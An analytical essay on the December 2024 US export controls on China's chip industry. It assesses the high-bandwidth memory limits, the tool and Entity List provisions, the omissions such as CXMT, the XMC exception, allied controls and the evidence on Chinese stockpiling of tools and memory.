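# Whether the December 2024 US chip rules came too late and too weak

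## The December 2024 rules and the two charges against them

On 2 December 2024 the US Commerce Department issued two rules that restrict what companies may sell to China's chip industry. They set the first country-wide limits on sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. They also required licences for more of the machines that print, etch, coat, measure and package chips, and added 140 organisations to a trade blacklist. This was the third big round of US chip controls on China, and it came seven weeks before President Biden left office. The officials responsible called the rules the strongest the United States had ever enacted, but critics who wanted tough controls complained almost at once that they were too late and too weak.

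Much of the dispute turns on which parts of an AI chip China can make for itself and which it has to buy.

### Logic, memory and lithography

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of processed silicon, called dies. One or more logic dies at the centre do the arithmetic, and several stacks of HBM sit next to them. Each stack has eight to twelve layers of memory silicon with thousands of vertical wires running through them. The stacks and logic dies share a densely wired base, so data has only a few millimetres to travel. The Ascend 910C, an AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei, has two logic dies and about eight stacks, judging by the totals in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

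The memory has to be fast because a language model produces text one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip must read the model's stored numbers from memory. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts conventional memory at 25 gigabytes per second and modern HBM at 3.35 terabytes per second, over 130 times more. (The larger figure is what an Nvidia H100 gets from all its stacks together.) If a model's numbers fill 67 gigabytes, one full read takes a fiftieth of a second at the HBM speed. At the conventional speed it takes nearly three seconds, and the logic dies are mostly idle during that time. A chip serving many users at once can share each read among them, but it still has to do the read. HBM has improved over successive generations (HBM2, HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and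 now HBM4), and the December 2024 rules cut China off from HBM2E and later.

Three companies dominate the supply of HBM. Harithas and Schumacher put their 2023 market shares at 53% for SK Hynix of South Korea, 38% for Samsung and 9% for Micron of the United States. Samsung mattered most to China. In *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), Dylan Patel, who heads the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said that Samsung's HBM fell short of what Nvidia wanted for its best products and that about 30% of it went to China. He also estimated that HBM accounts for roughly half the cost of manufacturing an AI chip. According to *Slaying Self-Reliance*, a December 2024 research note from Rhodium Group, Huawei's Ascend 910B used Samsung's HBM2E, a generation of memory that no Chinese company could yet produce.

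China could, however, make logic dies, though at high cost and with many failures. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures chips for Huawei. TSMC of Taiwan also made a great many Ascend dies for buyers fronting for Huawei, which complicates any estimate of how much SMIC can produce. SMIC has reached an advanced node, meaning a process of the 7-nanometre class or below, without the machines that normally make such a process practical.

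A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the silicon. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light; only ASML of the Netherlands makes them, and SMIC has none. SMIC's older deep ultraviolet machines can print lines about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure, but a 7-nanometre-class chip needs roughly half that spacing ("7 nanometres" is the name of the process, not a measurement). SMIC therefore uses multipatterning, which splits a layer's pattern across several passes so that the lines from one pass fall between those from another. TSMC used the same technique for its own early 7-nanometre chips. Each added pass requires more etching, coating and measuring, and a slight misalignment between passes can ruin a die, so costs rise and yield, the share of dies that work, falls. The extra steps also give a government trying to hold SMIC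 back reason to control etching and coating machines as well as lithography machines.

### Three rounds of controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, began the series on 7 October 2022. Under the rules announced in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), exporters needed licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips, or to supply Chinese factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or memory past certain thresholds. The limit on AI chips depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia promptly designed two products, the A800 and H800, that stayed under it. On 17 October 2023, BIS replaced that test with limits on computing power, both in total and per unit of chip area, as set out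 in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). It also controlled more tools and extended the chip restrictions to dozens of other countries through which goods might reach China. Neither round put a country-wide limit on HBM.

BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) listed new controls on HBM, 24 types of chipmaking tool and three types of software. It also listed 140 additions to the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that the government usually refuses, and announced two new foreign direct product rules. Such rules extend US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or tools. They allow Washington to stop Samsung and SK Hynix from selling Korean-made memory to Chinese buyers, because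 both companies make their chips on American machines. The main rule, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), took effect on 2 December and appeared in the Federal Register on 5 December, but exporters did not have to comply with the HBM limits or most of the new tool controls until 31 December. BIS has since added more controls. Its newest rule, in force from 19 November 2026, covers data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

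### Critics and defenders

The best-known critic is Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at CSIS. In CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, written in the weeks after the announcement, Allen argued that the rules would have much less impact because Chinese firms had stockpiled between the time US intentions became clear and the time the rules took effect. He also thought the rules should have covered more companies, above all CXMT, China's leading maker of ordinary memory and its best hope for HBM.

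SemiAnalysis made a similar case from industry data. Five weeks before the rules, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) described in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* an overhead track that carried silicon wafers between two SMIC buildings, one on the Entity List and the other free to import advanced tools. They argued that controls that blacklisted one factory at a time were easy to get around.

Unnamed US officials told the Washington Post, in a report that Stars and Stripes reprinted, that the administration had softened the package to accommodate American toolmakers and the Dutch and Japanese governments, and that the months of negotiation gave China time to stock up. Some of these officials may have lost the internal argument they were describing, and their accounts partly conflict. Two said that toolmakers had lobbied to relax the controls on Huawei's factories and had found the Commerce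 Department receptive, but that the White House and other departments rejected the change. A third said lobbying played no part in the decision.

None of these critics opposed chip controls as such, and they gave the rules some credit. Allen told Welch and Schneider that the package was "undeniably stronger" than the 2023 update. Patel called the memory ban necessary. Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, gave the package a C+.

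Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, led the defence, calling the package "the strongest controls ever enacted by the U.S." to degrade China's ability to make the most advanced chips (SiliconANGLE, 2024). She attributed the delay to the need to win over other governments, which takes months, because a ban on American tools achieves little if China can buy the same thing from Japan, Korea or Europe. A senior official also told Axios that Commerce had consulted companies and industry groups while drafting the rules, to keep the United States competitive (*Commerce Department hits China with sweeping export controls*, 2024). Critics blame those consultations for the rules' shortcomings.

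Rhodium Group, a private research firm, thought the press had understated the rules' potential impact. It argued that the new foreign direct product rules and the blacklistings reinforced one another and could seriously harm Huawei and SMIC, provided that allies adopted matching controls.

In its announcement, BIS said the rules were aimed at slowing China's development of advanced AI with military uses and "impairing" its effort to build its own chip industry. Both aims are modest as worded, and rules that left China producing AI chips, but noticeably fewer of them, would have met them.

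### What "too late" can mean

Critics use the phrase for at least three different complaints, and the evidence for one does little for the others.

One complaint is that the government acted long after it knew, or should have known, that the existing controls had holes. For chipmaking tools, the warning signs go back to at least July 2022, before the first round of controls, when SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre chips. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, declared on 12 September 2023 that the controls were failing, and two months later Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War*, called US licensing of tools surprisingly loose. The warnings about memory came later. According to Allen, American commentators first suggested HBM as a logical next target around the beginning of 2024. By these dates, the tool controls came about fifteen months after the September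 2023 warning, and the memory ban came ten or eleven months after the first suggestions. Outside warnings show that the information was available, but not that officials had worked out which tools to control or which allies would go along. Internal records that could settle the matter are mostly not public.

A second complaint concerns warning time, the interval between the first public hint of a control and the day it took effect. The evidence compares the dates of public signals with monthly purchases, though some signals were much more useful to buyers than others. In March 2024 Raimondo told reporters in Manila that broader chip controls were constantly under consideration (Fortune, 2024), which gave buyers little to act on. In late July Reuters reported that HBM was a likely target, and by early August there were reports of massive Chinese stockpiling. Compliance was still five months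 away. For the last 29 days, buyers had official notice of exactly what would be banned because BIS had published the rules, and Schneider predicted that planes full of HBM would fly to China over the holidays. Patel explained the grace period by saying that Samsung's older memory had few other buyers, so an immediate ban would have left the inventory unsold.

A sharp jump in purchases right after a specific signal is much better evidence that the signal prompted stockpiling than a high total for the year. Rhodium Group puts the start of HBM stockpiling in early 2024, months before the Reuters story, so some Chinese firms were guessing before there was any specific signal. A rise in purchases may also reflect growing production as well as hoarding.

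The third version is the most demanding. It holds that the rules came so late that China already had enough in store to last until its own suppliers were ready. For memory this reduces to a comparison. If *S* is the number of stacks in store when the ban took hold, *u* the number that chipmakers use per month and *T* the number of months until Chinese factories can supply HBM in volume, the stock bridges the gap when

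*S / u* ≥ *T*.

All three quantities are uncertain. Smuggling adds to *S*, and Huawei can lower *u* by making fewer chips, though the ban would then have reduced its output. *T* has turned out to be long. According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese maker had HBM in volume almost 23 months after the compliance date, although Huawei was by then shipping HBM of its own without naming the source. Stockpiled memory also becomes outdated. Rhodium Group called stockpiling a short-term fix partly because Nvidia was already moving to HBM3E while Huawei was still using HBM2E. Stockpiled tools are different because they don't get used up the way memory stacks do. Their usefulness depends on how long they keep running without foreign parts and servicing.

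Five months' warning clearly helped Chinese buyers stockpile memory, but if those stocks ran out before Chinese-made memory became available, the ban still came in time to cause a shortage.

### What "too weak" can mean

"Too weak" often means weaker than what the administration had been considering. That claim can be checked against leaked drafts, officials' accounts and the list of companies that were dropped. The Washington Post's sources said the final blacklist lacked some factories that the administration had considered including, and analysts pointed to the absence of CXMT and several newer SMIC plants. These omissions are good evidence that bargaining took place but weaker evidence about the rules' effects, because officials may put items in an early draft that they expect to trade away.

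The claim that the rules were weaker than allies would have accepted is harder to test, because it depends on what Japan and the Netherlands refused and what they would have conceded under pressure. Officials told the Washington Post that both governments agreed to stop sending specialised parts containing US technology to Chinese makers of advanced chips, but would not bar their engineers from servicing the machines there, a ban that would have required new legislation. Allen cites an unconfirmed report that Japan argued forcefully against blacklisting CXMT. Schneider argues that allied consent was never legally necessary, because Washington could have applied the foreign direct product rule to Japanese and Dutch firms and threatened them with fines. That is probably right as a matter of law, but whether the allies would have complied or retaliated is a guess, and the Dutch and Japanese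 governments declined to comment on the talks.

The remaining meaning, too weak to limit Chinese output, is the one that bears on BIS's stated aims. The evidence is production. Analysts measure it in wafer starts per month (the number of silicon discs a factory begins to process), in working dies, in finished chips, or in H100-equivalents, which express the computing power of different chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. None of these settles the question alone, because the comparison that counts is with what China would have made without the rules. It also matters which part runs short. Ignoring losses in packaging, a supply of *D* logic dies and *S* memory stacks yields

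min(*D* / 2, *S* / 8)

If Huawei has enough dies for a million Ascend 910Cs but enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for only half a million, it can finish only half a million, however many more dies SMIC makes. The memory ban can therefore limit production even if the tool controls have many gaps. Patel and colleagues came to roughly that view in September 2025. They complained that the government had signaled the memory ban months in advance and had left CXMT off the Entity List, but they still judged that the controls had constrained Chinese chip production, because HBM had become the bottleneck. They forecast that Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025, assuming that no more foreign memory reached China.

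## What the rules covered and what was dropped during drafting

The final rules are public in the Federal Register, but the earlier drafts are still private, and outsiders know about them mainly from unnamed officials. This makes claims about what the rules cover much easier to check than claims about what officials dropped and why.

The rules control chipmaking tools in three ways. First, tools useful only for advanced chips are on a country-wide list, and selling one to any factory in China requires a licence. Second, for tools that also serve older chips, the requirement depends on the buyer. Sellers need a licence to supply American tools to any company on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) also marks 16 organisations with a "Footnote 5", which extends the requirement to many foreign-made tools. Third, under an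 end-use control dating from 2022, a seller needs a licence for almost any American item that it knows is going to a Chinese plant making advanced chips. Several of the disputed omissions leave only this end-use control in place, and it does not apply when the seller does not know what the buyer will make.

### High-bandwidth memory

The 2022 and 2023 rules set no country-wide limit on HBM, so Samsung could sell it to almost any company in China until December 2024. A 2020 foreign direct product rule covered sales to Huawei of foreign chips made with American tools, but a seller broke it only if it knew Huawei was behind the order. Under the new limit, sales to any Chinese company or its subsidiaries abroad need a licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse. CSIS gives the example of a Huawei subsidiary in Vietnam, which cannot legally buy advanced HBM there.

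Commentators disagree about which memory the limit covers. CSIS puts the threshold at 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre and concludes that China may still import HBM2 under certain conditions, but not HBM2E. SemiAnalysis has said the ban covers only memory more advanced than HBM2E. The difference matters because Huawei's Ascend 910B used HBM2E.

In the published rule, BIS divides an HBM stack's bandwidth by the area it covers, so that companies cannot avoid the limit by using more, smaller stacks. The control starts at 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, not 3.3. BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded that threshold. The 3.3 figure is the ceiling for a licence exception, which lets some sales go ahead without an application.

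By the usual manufacturers' figures, a standard HBM2 stack carries 256 gigabytes per second and covers about 92 square millimetres:

256 / 92 ≈ 2.8

That is above 2 and below 3.3, so HBM2 falls under the control but can qualify for the exception. (The fastest HBM2, at 307 gigabytes per second, is just above 3.3.) HBM2E carries 410 to 460 gigabytes per second on about 110 square millimetres, or 3.7 to 4.2, which is too high for the exception. CSIS is right that the rules ban HBM2E, although it mistook the ceiling of the exception for the start of the control. SemiAnalysis's description is wrong, at least for HBM2E sold on its own.

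The exception is also narrower than CSIS implies in saying that Huawei could still acquire HBM2 legally. The seller must come from the United States or a close partner country and must sell directly to the company that designed the chip. That company must not be barred from receiving the memory, and Huawei is barred. The finished chip must also stay below the performance limits for AI chips. If a Chinese plant does the packaging, it must send the finished chips back to the memory seller, who counts the stacks and must explain any discrepancy above 1% before shipping more.

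The limit also leaves a larger gap because it covers only HBM sold as a separate part. Once HBM shares a package with a processor, only the processor's computing power counts. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20, a chip with HBM3 that it had designed to stay under the 2023 limits. In theory, someone could also attach HBM to a processor weak enough to be legal, ship the package to China and then remove the memory.

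The grace period extended slightly beyond the compliance date of 31 December. Goods already on a carrier by 6 January 2025 could continue to China under the old rules if the export was complete by 3 February.

### Tools, parts and front companies

American toolmakers had greatly expanded their factories abroad over the previous five years, which CSIS argues was to keep supplying China while technically complying with US law. A machine built in Malaysia generally fell outside that law if American content made up no more than a quarter of its value, so the maker could sell it to a Malaysian distributor, which could sell it on to China. The two new foreign direct product rules cover any tool on the relevant lists that contains a chip made with American equipment. Almost every chip factory uses such equipment, so exporters must treat even one chip inside a tool as a sign that the rules apply.

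South Korean toolmakers had also been free of these controls, and Seoul had adopted no equivalent. CSIS saw a significant risk that Korean deposition machines, which lay thin films on the wafer, would replace American ones. The most advanced Korean tools now need a US licence to go anywhere in China. Tools also used to make older chips need one when shipped from South Korea only if they fall into a single category and a Footnote 5 organisation is involved. CSIS therefore slightly overstates the rules' reach when it describes South Korea's exports as fully subject to them.

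China's own toolmakers still needed foreign parts. American exporters already needed licences for many of these, but only for parts used in "front-end" machines, which make circuits on the wafer. A buyer could say that a part was for a packaging machine and then put it into an etcher. BIS dropped the distinction. It also made clear that an American part still needs a licence if it is built into a foreign-made component before going to a Chinese toolmaker. Most of the 140 new Entity List entries are Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries, including Naura, one of the country's largest. By default, BIS refuses licences to supply these companies with anything subject to US export law.

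The 140 listed entities do not include AMEC, which CSIS counts alongside Naura as a leading Chinese toolmaker and a reported member of Huawei's supply network. BIS only removed AMEC from a programme that had let it import certain American goods without individual licences, and AMEC had asked to leave. The toolmakers that were listed also lack the Footnote 5 designation, so Japanese or European parts with little American content can still reach them unless allied governments object.

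Front companies were the remaining gap. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and the flash-memory maker YMTC had bought American equipment through shell companies and partner firms. These sales did not break the end-use control if the exporter had no reason to know where the goods would end up. BIS responded by listing some of the suspected buyers, including two SMIC affiliates that it said had acquired or tried to acquire American tools that might support production at blacklisted plants.

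BIS also gave exporters eight new warning signs, or red flags, which they must resolve before shipping. One is an order for advanced-chip tools from a factory that makes older-generation chips. Another is an order from a distributor that has no factory, for a machine that the maker normally customises for its user. Red flags also include a new customer that shares managers or lead engineers with a blacklisted company, or that requests an item designed for one. Another is a plant joined by a bridge or tunnel to one that makes advanced chips. This closely matches the SMIC site that SemiAnalysis had described five weeks earlier, where an overhead wafer track links the buildings. Exporters must now treat such connected buildings as a single plant unless BIS issues an opinion that the connected plant does not make advanced chips.

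The red flags make it harder for companies to claim ignorance, but still rely on them to investigate their own customers. CSIS welcomed the red flags but found it "disheartening" that they had taken two years. It was also uneasy about the opinions, which BIS generally writes without consulting other departments and rarely publishes. Industry sources told CSIS that earlier opinions had done much to expand legal tool sales to China.

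### The omission of CXMT

CXMT is the omission critics mention most. Five days before the rules came out, the Bloomberg report *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (Hawkins, 2024) singled it out among the Huawei suppliers that officials had decided not to list.

The rules still restricted CXMT in part, because BIS changed its definition of advanced memory. The old definition depended on how closely a chip's lines were spaced. Memory makers could redesign their cells or stack dies without crossing that threshold, and the definition did not cover HBM. Under the new definition, memory is advanced if it holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. An 8-gigabyte HBM2 stack holds 64 gigabits on about 92 square millimetres, or roughly 0.7, so making even HBM2 now counts as advanced production. An exporter who knows that CXMT will use a tool for HBM therefore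 needs a licence. BIS also added some of the machines that etch the vertical connections through an HBM stack to the country-wide list, which applies regardless of the buyer's intentions.

CXMT's position is much better for most other tools. The rules introduced controls on machines specific to making dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the ordinary working memory that CXMT produces and that HBM is made from. These controls cover etchers that cut the deep, narrow holes for a memory cell's capacitor and machines that deposit the insulator inside those holes. But both types of machine are on the list whose controls depend on the buyer, and CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is not one of the marked buyers. It can go on importing them for chips below the advanced threshold, and only the end-use control restricts it from using them for HBM later. BIS wrote that the new definition was not intended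 to change the current impact of its controls on end users, which suggests it meant to leave CXMT's existing business alone.

That business was growing fast. CXMT's capacity rose from 70,000 wafers per month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, and the company was aiming for 300,000, according to figures from the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes that CSIS took from Tom's Hardware. CSIS concludes that the toolmakers found these orders too attractive to turn down. That is a reasonable inference about their motive, but it doesn't show that the toolmakers decided the outcome.

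CSIS argued for listing CXMT because its ordinary memory business could help it make HBM. Producing ordinary memory at scale gives engineers experience, and importing machines leaves fewer gaps for Chinese toolmakers to fill. China's lack of extreme ultraviolet lithography also matters less for memory than for logic chips. Micron remained competitive in most kinds of memory without it and planned to start using it only in 2025. A listing would have made it harder for CXMT to expand and obtain spare parts, though it would not have recovered machines already in its factories.

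### Huawei's other suppliers, SMIC and XMC

Hawkins's sources said that officials had considered listing six Huawei suppliers and knew of at least half a dozen more, but by late November planned to list only some of the six. The final rule names ten companies specifically for their links to Huawei, but seven of them seem, judging mostly by their names, to be tool, instrument or optics firms. The other three, the chipmakers Pengxinxu, SwaySure and Si'En Qingdao, all have the Footnote 5 mark, though BIS will consider exports of less sensitive tools to Pengxinxu and SwaySure case by case. Hawkins named only CXMT among the suppliers dropped, so it is impossible to say exactly how many of the six were left off.

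The complaint that the rules left out most of SMIC's plants needs some qualification. SMIC and ten of its affiliates were already on the Entity List, and BIS changed its licensing policy for all eleven to a general presumption of denial. It also applied the Footnote 5 designation to the parent company, three manufacturing units and the two newly listed affiliates. Hawkins's sources had said that two SMIC factories would join the list. They may have meant these two affiliates, whose names suggest research centres rather than volume plants.

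Analysts noticed that newer plants were missing from the list. Listings at that time applied only to the legal entities named, so they did not automatically cover a new subsidiary. SMIC's older companies in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Tianjin are on the list but without Footnote 5, which leaves them freer to buy foreign-made tools that are also used to make older chips.

BIS put XMC, a memory company in Wuhan, on the Entity List with a Footnote 5 designation because of a significant risk that it would become involved in advanced chips, but also made it the only company eligible for a new exception called Restricted Fabrication Facility. The exception lets toolmakers supply XMC with older kinds of equipment without applying for a licence. They must notify BIS 45 days before each shipment, report the installation of tools within 30 days and confirm every year that XMC is not using the tools for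 advanced chips. The exception does not cover installing or maintaining more advanced machines that XMC already owns.

BIS expected about 306 advance notices a year under the exception. Only one company was eligible, which implies several hundred shipments a year to a firm that BIS describes as a risk in the same rules, unless BIS already expected other companies to become eligible.

CSIS found the exception for XMC more worrying than the omission of CXMT. XMC is a subsidiary of YMTC and reportedly Huawei's main partner for making HBM, with plans for a large expansion. CSIS's industry sources called it arguably the most important of the companies through which YMTC's network kept buying American equipment after YMTC was blacklisted in 2022. If XMC misuses a tool, BIS may find out only after the tool is installed. The exception treated XMC more leniently than YMTC, but XMC still faced tighter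 rules than before because it had not been on the Entity List until December 2024.

### Japan, the Netherlands and older lithography machines

Japan and the Netherlands are home to most of the serious competitors to American toolmakers, and both are among 33 countries exempt from the main licence requirements of the new foreign direct product rules. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) describes such rules as forcing "de facto compliance by other nations". That is a fair description for Malaysia or Singapore, but not for Japan or the Netherlands.

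The text does not require the 33 exempt countries, which include Japan and the Netherlands, to have equivalent controls, although CSIS at one point describes the exemption as conditional on them. Countries off the list, such as South Korea, can earn an exemption for the most advanced tools by adopting equivalent controls. BIS justified exempting the listed countries without this condition by saying that their governments belong to international export control groups and have the legal authority to restrict key tools. But those governments may not use that authority, and the exemption removed one means of pressing them to do so. Japanese and Dutch companies can still need a US licence for shipments from countries off the list, which CSIS thinks gives them less reason to move production abroad.

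The rules also relaxed some controls. BIS moved seven types of tool from the list that applies country-wide to the list that applies only to certain buyers, on the grounds that ordinary factories making older chips use them too. The seven include certain etching, deposition and cleaning machines, as well as the less advanced immersion lithography machines, which print through a layer of water to get finer detail. Officials told CSIS that the country-wide limit now starts at the performance of ASML's NXT:2000i. BIS acknowledged that the tools it moved can help make advanced chips.

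For the lithography machines, Dutch export controls may be part of the explanation. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own licences for the two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The US rule that covers such machines because of their American content does not apply when the exporting country controls them itself, so the Dutch government now mainly decides whether a Chinese factory gets one.

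BIS put more effort into limiting what Chinese chipmakers could do with their older machines. It added controls on equipment that measures how well successive patterns line up, on the dense carbon layers used in multipatterning, and on software that splits a design into several masks. It also controlled know-how that would raise a lithography machine's output by more than 1%. Most of these controls apply only to particular buyers, and CSIS's government sources said the controls would have the most impact once allies adopted them too.

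### Who pressed for the omissions

The evidence about who wanted each change is uneven.

| What the rules left out or softened | Who reportedly pressed for it | How good the sourcing is |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA; the Japanese government | Hawkins's unnamed sources for the toolmakers; one unconfirmed DigiTimes report for Japan |
| Other Huawei suppliers | The same three toolmakers | Hawkins's unnamed sources, who did not name the companies dropped |
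| Newer SMIC plants | No one specifically, though the toolmakers opposed US-only limits on important Chinese customers | An inference from their general position |
| Tools shipped from Japan and the Netherlands | Both governments | Unnamed sources, but the published exemption fits their account |
| Older immersion lithography machines | No one named | BIS published its reason but not the discussions behind it |
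| The XMC exception | No one named by CSIS or Hawkins | The terms are public, but their origin is not |

Hawkins's report deserves more trust than most anonymously sourced accounts because readers could soon check much of it. Her sources correctly predicted the omission of CXMT, the focus on toolmakers, the limits on memory and the exemption for Japan and the Netherlands. People who knew the late draft that well probably knew the earlier ones. This makes their statement that officials had considered six Huawei suppliers somewhat more credible, but it does much less to support any claim about why officials dropped some of those suppliers.

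The three American toolmakers had argued for months against unilateral US limits on major Chinese customers and warned of catastrophic harm to their business. Hawkins called the outcome a "partial win" for them. The result matches what they asked for, but Japan and the Netherlands wanted it too, and officials gave the Washington Post conflicting accounts of whether lobbying made a difference.

The best-documented case of industry influence is minor. A general licence lets companies from the United States and partner countries have less sensitive tool parts made in China, and BIS stated in the rule that it was extending this licence until the end of 2026 after discussions with industry. This confirms that companies could win changes, but it has no bearing on CXMT.

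The claim about Japan and CXMT is the weakest in the table. According to CSIS, DigiTimes attributed it to people in China's chip supply chain, who may not have known what Japan told the United States. The claim is plausible because CXMT was a large and growing customer for toolmakers. CSIS also raises the possibility that Japan threatened to keep approving sales to CXMT whatever the United States did.

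### What the share prices show

Japanese toolmakers' shares jumped after the Bloomberg report. Tokyo Electron rose by as much as 10%, Kokusai Electric by 23% and Screen Holdings by about 10%. The gains suggest that the late draft was milder than investors had feared, but they don't show how much the rules would affect Chinese chip production or who had persuaded whom.

The jump is also hard to reconcile with the American toolmakers' main argument. If US-only blacklistings would have handed their Chinese business to Japanese rivals, news that Washington had dropped some of them should have disappointed the rivals' shareholders. The most likely explanation is that investors had expected Washington or Tokyo to restrict Japanese companies as well. The report announced the exemption for Japan and the omission of CXMT together, so the share prices don't show how much each contributed to the jump.

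### Foreign rivals and later allied controls

The American toolmakers' argument is strong for machines that a foreign competitor also makes. If Tokyo Electron can supply a similar etcher, banning Lam's version does little harm to China, and Lam loses the sale. BIS accepted some of this reasoning. By default, it considers applications for Footnote 5 companies case by case when a foreign tool outside the rules can do the same job, but for most of these companies it has specified a presumption of refusal instead.

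American toolmakers had warned that US-only restrictions would shift sales to Japanese and Dutch firms. That argument is weaker where the American machine has no close substitute, and it depends on Washington leaving the foreign competitors alone. In the summer of 2024, American officials had threatened to apply a foreign direct product rule to Japanese and Dutch sales, an idea both governments considered a draconian overreach. By exempting the two countries, the administration made the shift in sales more likely.

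How much business could shift to Japanese and Dutch toolmakers depended on whether their governments imposed similar controls. Both had already matched some of the 2022 US controls, and Japan had required licences to export immersion lithography and other advanced tools since July 2023. In late November 2024, Hawkins's sources saw little interest from either government in adding more controls before Donald Trump returned to office.

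The Dutch and Japanese governments did tighten their own controls somewhat. In January 2025 the Dutch government announced that it would require licences for more measuring and inspection equipment from 1 April. Around the same time Japan proposed controls on more chip-related items and added Chinese organisations to its list of foreign end users of concern. These steps brought the two countries closer to the American rules for particular kinds of equipment, but neither adopted the American presumption that licences would be refused for a wide range of tools bound for named Chinese factories. In early 2025, a Chinese plant that could no longer buy a tool for older chips from an American company could often still look for one in Japan or the Netherlands.

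## Trade and sales records on stockpiled chipmaking tools

Chinese chipmakers bought huge amounts of foreign tools in the two years before the December 2024 rules, and spent about as much in the year after. Critics treat the earlier purchases as a stockpile that weakened the rules in advance. Some of the buying was stockpiling, but much of it also fits a subsidised building boom. The clearest rush came in late 2023, just before Dutch controls.

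### Purchases from 2022 to 2024

Spending on chipmaking tools in China rose 35% in 2024 to $49.6 billion, according to the industry association SEMI (2025). The 2024 total was 42% of world sales, and the growth rate implies spending of about $36.7 billion in 2023. Chinese customs recorded a lower figure for 2024, $47.1 billion of imports, according to TrendForce's *China's 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025). The research firm TechInsights put spending at $41 billion, according to Yang and Li's *China's semiconductor equipment purchases to decline in 2025, report finds*. The counts probably cover different ranges of equipment, and such totals usually include purchases by plants that foreign companies like Samsung run in China.

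The best company data come from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee obtained sales records from the five largest toolmakers, which hold 80–85% of the world market. It found that their sales to China grew 66% between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2024, to $38 billion, and that China's share of their revenue rose from about 25% to 39%.

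The 2024 shares in the table below are the committee's figures, as reported by TrendForce (2025). The 2025 shares come from the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese chip tool makers booked record 2025 revenues*, except for Tokyo Electron's, which comes from the same site's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*.

| Company | End of fiscal 2024 | China's share of revenue, fiscal 2024 | China's share of revenue, fiscal 2025 |
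|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron | March 2024 | 44% | over 40% |
| Lam Research | June 2024 | 42% | over 30% |
| KLA | June 2024 | 41% | over 30% |
| Applied Materials | October 2024 | 36% | over 30% |
| ASML | December 2024 | 36% | 29% |

Three of the five companies' 2024 fiscal years had ended before that summer's leaks. Most of the $38 billion therefore can't be a reaction to news about the December rules, though it may be a reaction to earlier controls or a general expectation of more.

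### Stockpiling or expansion

Sales figures don't show why buyers bought the tools. A chipmaker may be stockpiling tools it expects to lose access to, or equipping a new plant to make older types of chips that its customers want. A local government may also be paying for a plant that will never have enough customers. Many of the machines could be bought for any of these reasons.

In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published six days before the December 2024 rules, Gregory Allen favoured the stockpiling explanation, arguing that Chinese firms were "pulling demand forward". The US government had said since 2022 that it would update the controls every year, so buyers could expect more restrictions without a leak. But the sales data Allen collected are weak evidence of stockpiling, because Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA's revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere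 in every year from 2016, well before the main controls.

The toolmakers' own statements are better evidence. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and of ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers would probably soon buy less because they were struggling to "digest" the tools and spare parts they had. A month later a Lam executive described "inventory stocking" in China over several years. Allen concludes that many of the tools had not yet been installed. He is probably right about some of them, but CSIS cites no count of machines in storage, and a plant may also need months to bring installed machines into full production. A count of uninstalled machines would be the most useful figure for settling the question, and the toolmakers could probably supply one, since their engineers normally install the machines.

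The toolmakers also gave investors a more ordinary explanation, generally saying that China was building capacity for older chips. Rhodium Group expected China to add more of this capacity over the next few years than the rest of the world combined. In 2023, SEMI's chief executive likewise credited demand for older-generation technology, according to Circuits Assembly's *Q3 Semiconductor Equipment Billings Drop 11%, SEMI Reports*.

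The types of tool bought help to distinguish between the explanations, because a stockpiler should favour machines that are hard to replace and likely to be banned. Rhodium Group found in customs data that the average price of lithography systems entering China rose by more than 200% between early 2022 and early 2024. The average price of ASML's comparable machines worldwide rose by about 20% over the same period. Charging Chinese buyers more for the same machines can't explain much of the gap, since China took roughly 90% of those ASML sales in early 2024, so the buyers must have moved to more advanced machines. The shift was especially strong in Shanghai, where SMIC has its 7-nanometre lines, and in Shenzhen, where Huawei's partner plants are. This is the best evidence that some of the purchases were meant for making advanced chips.

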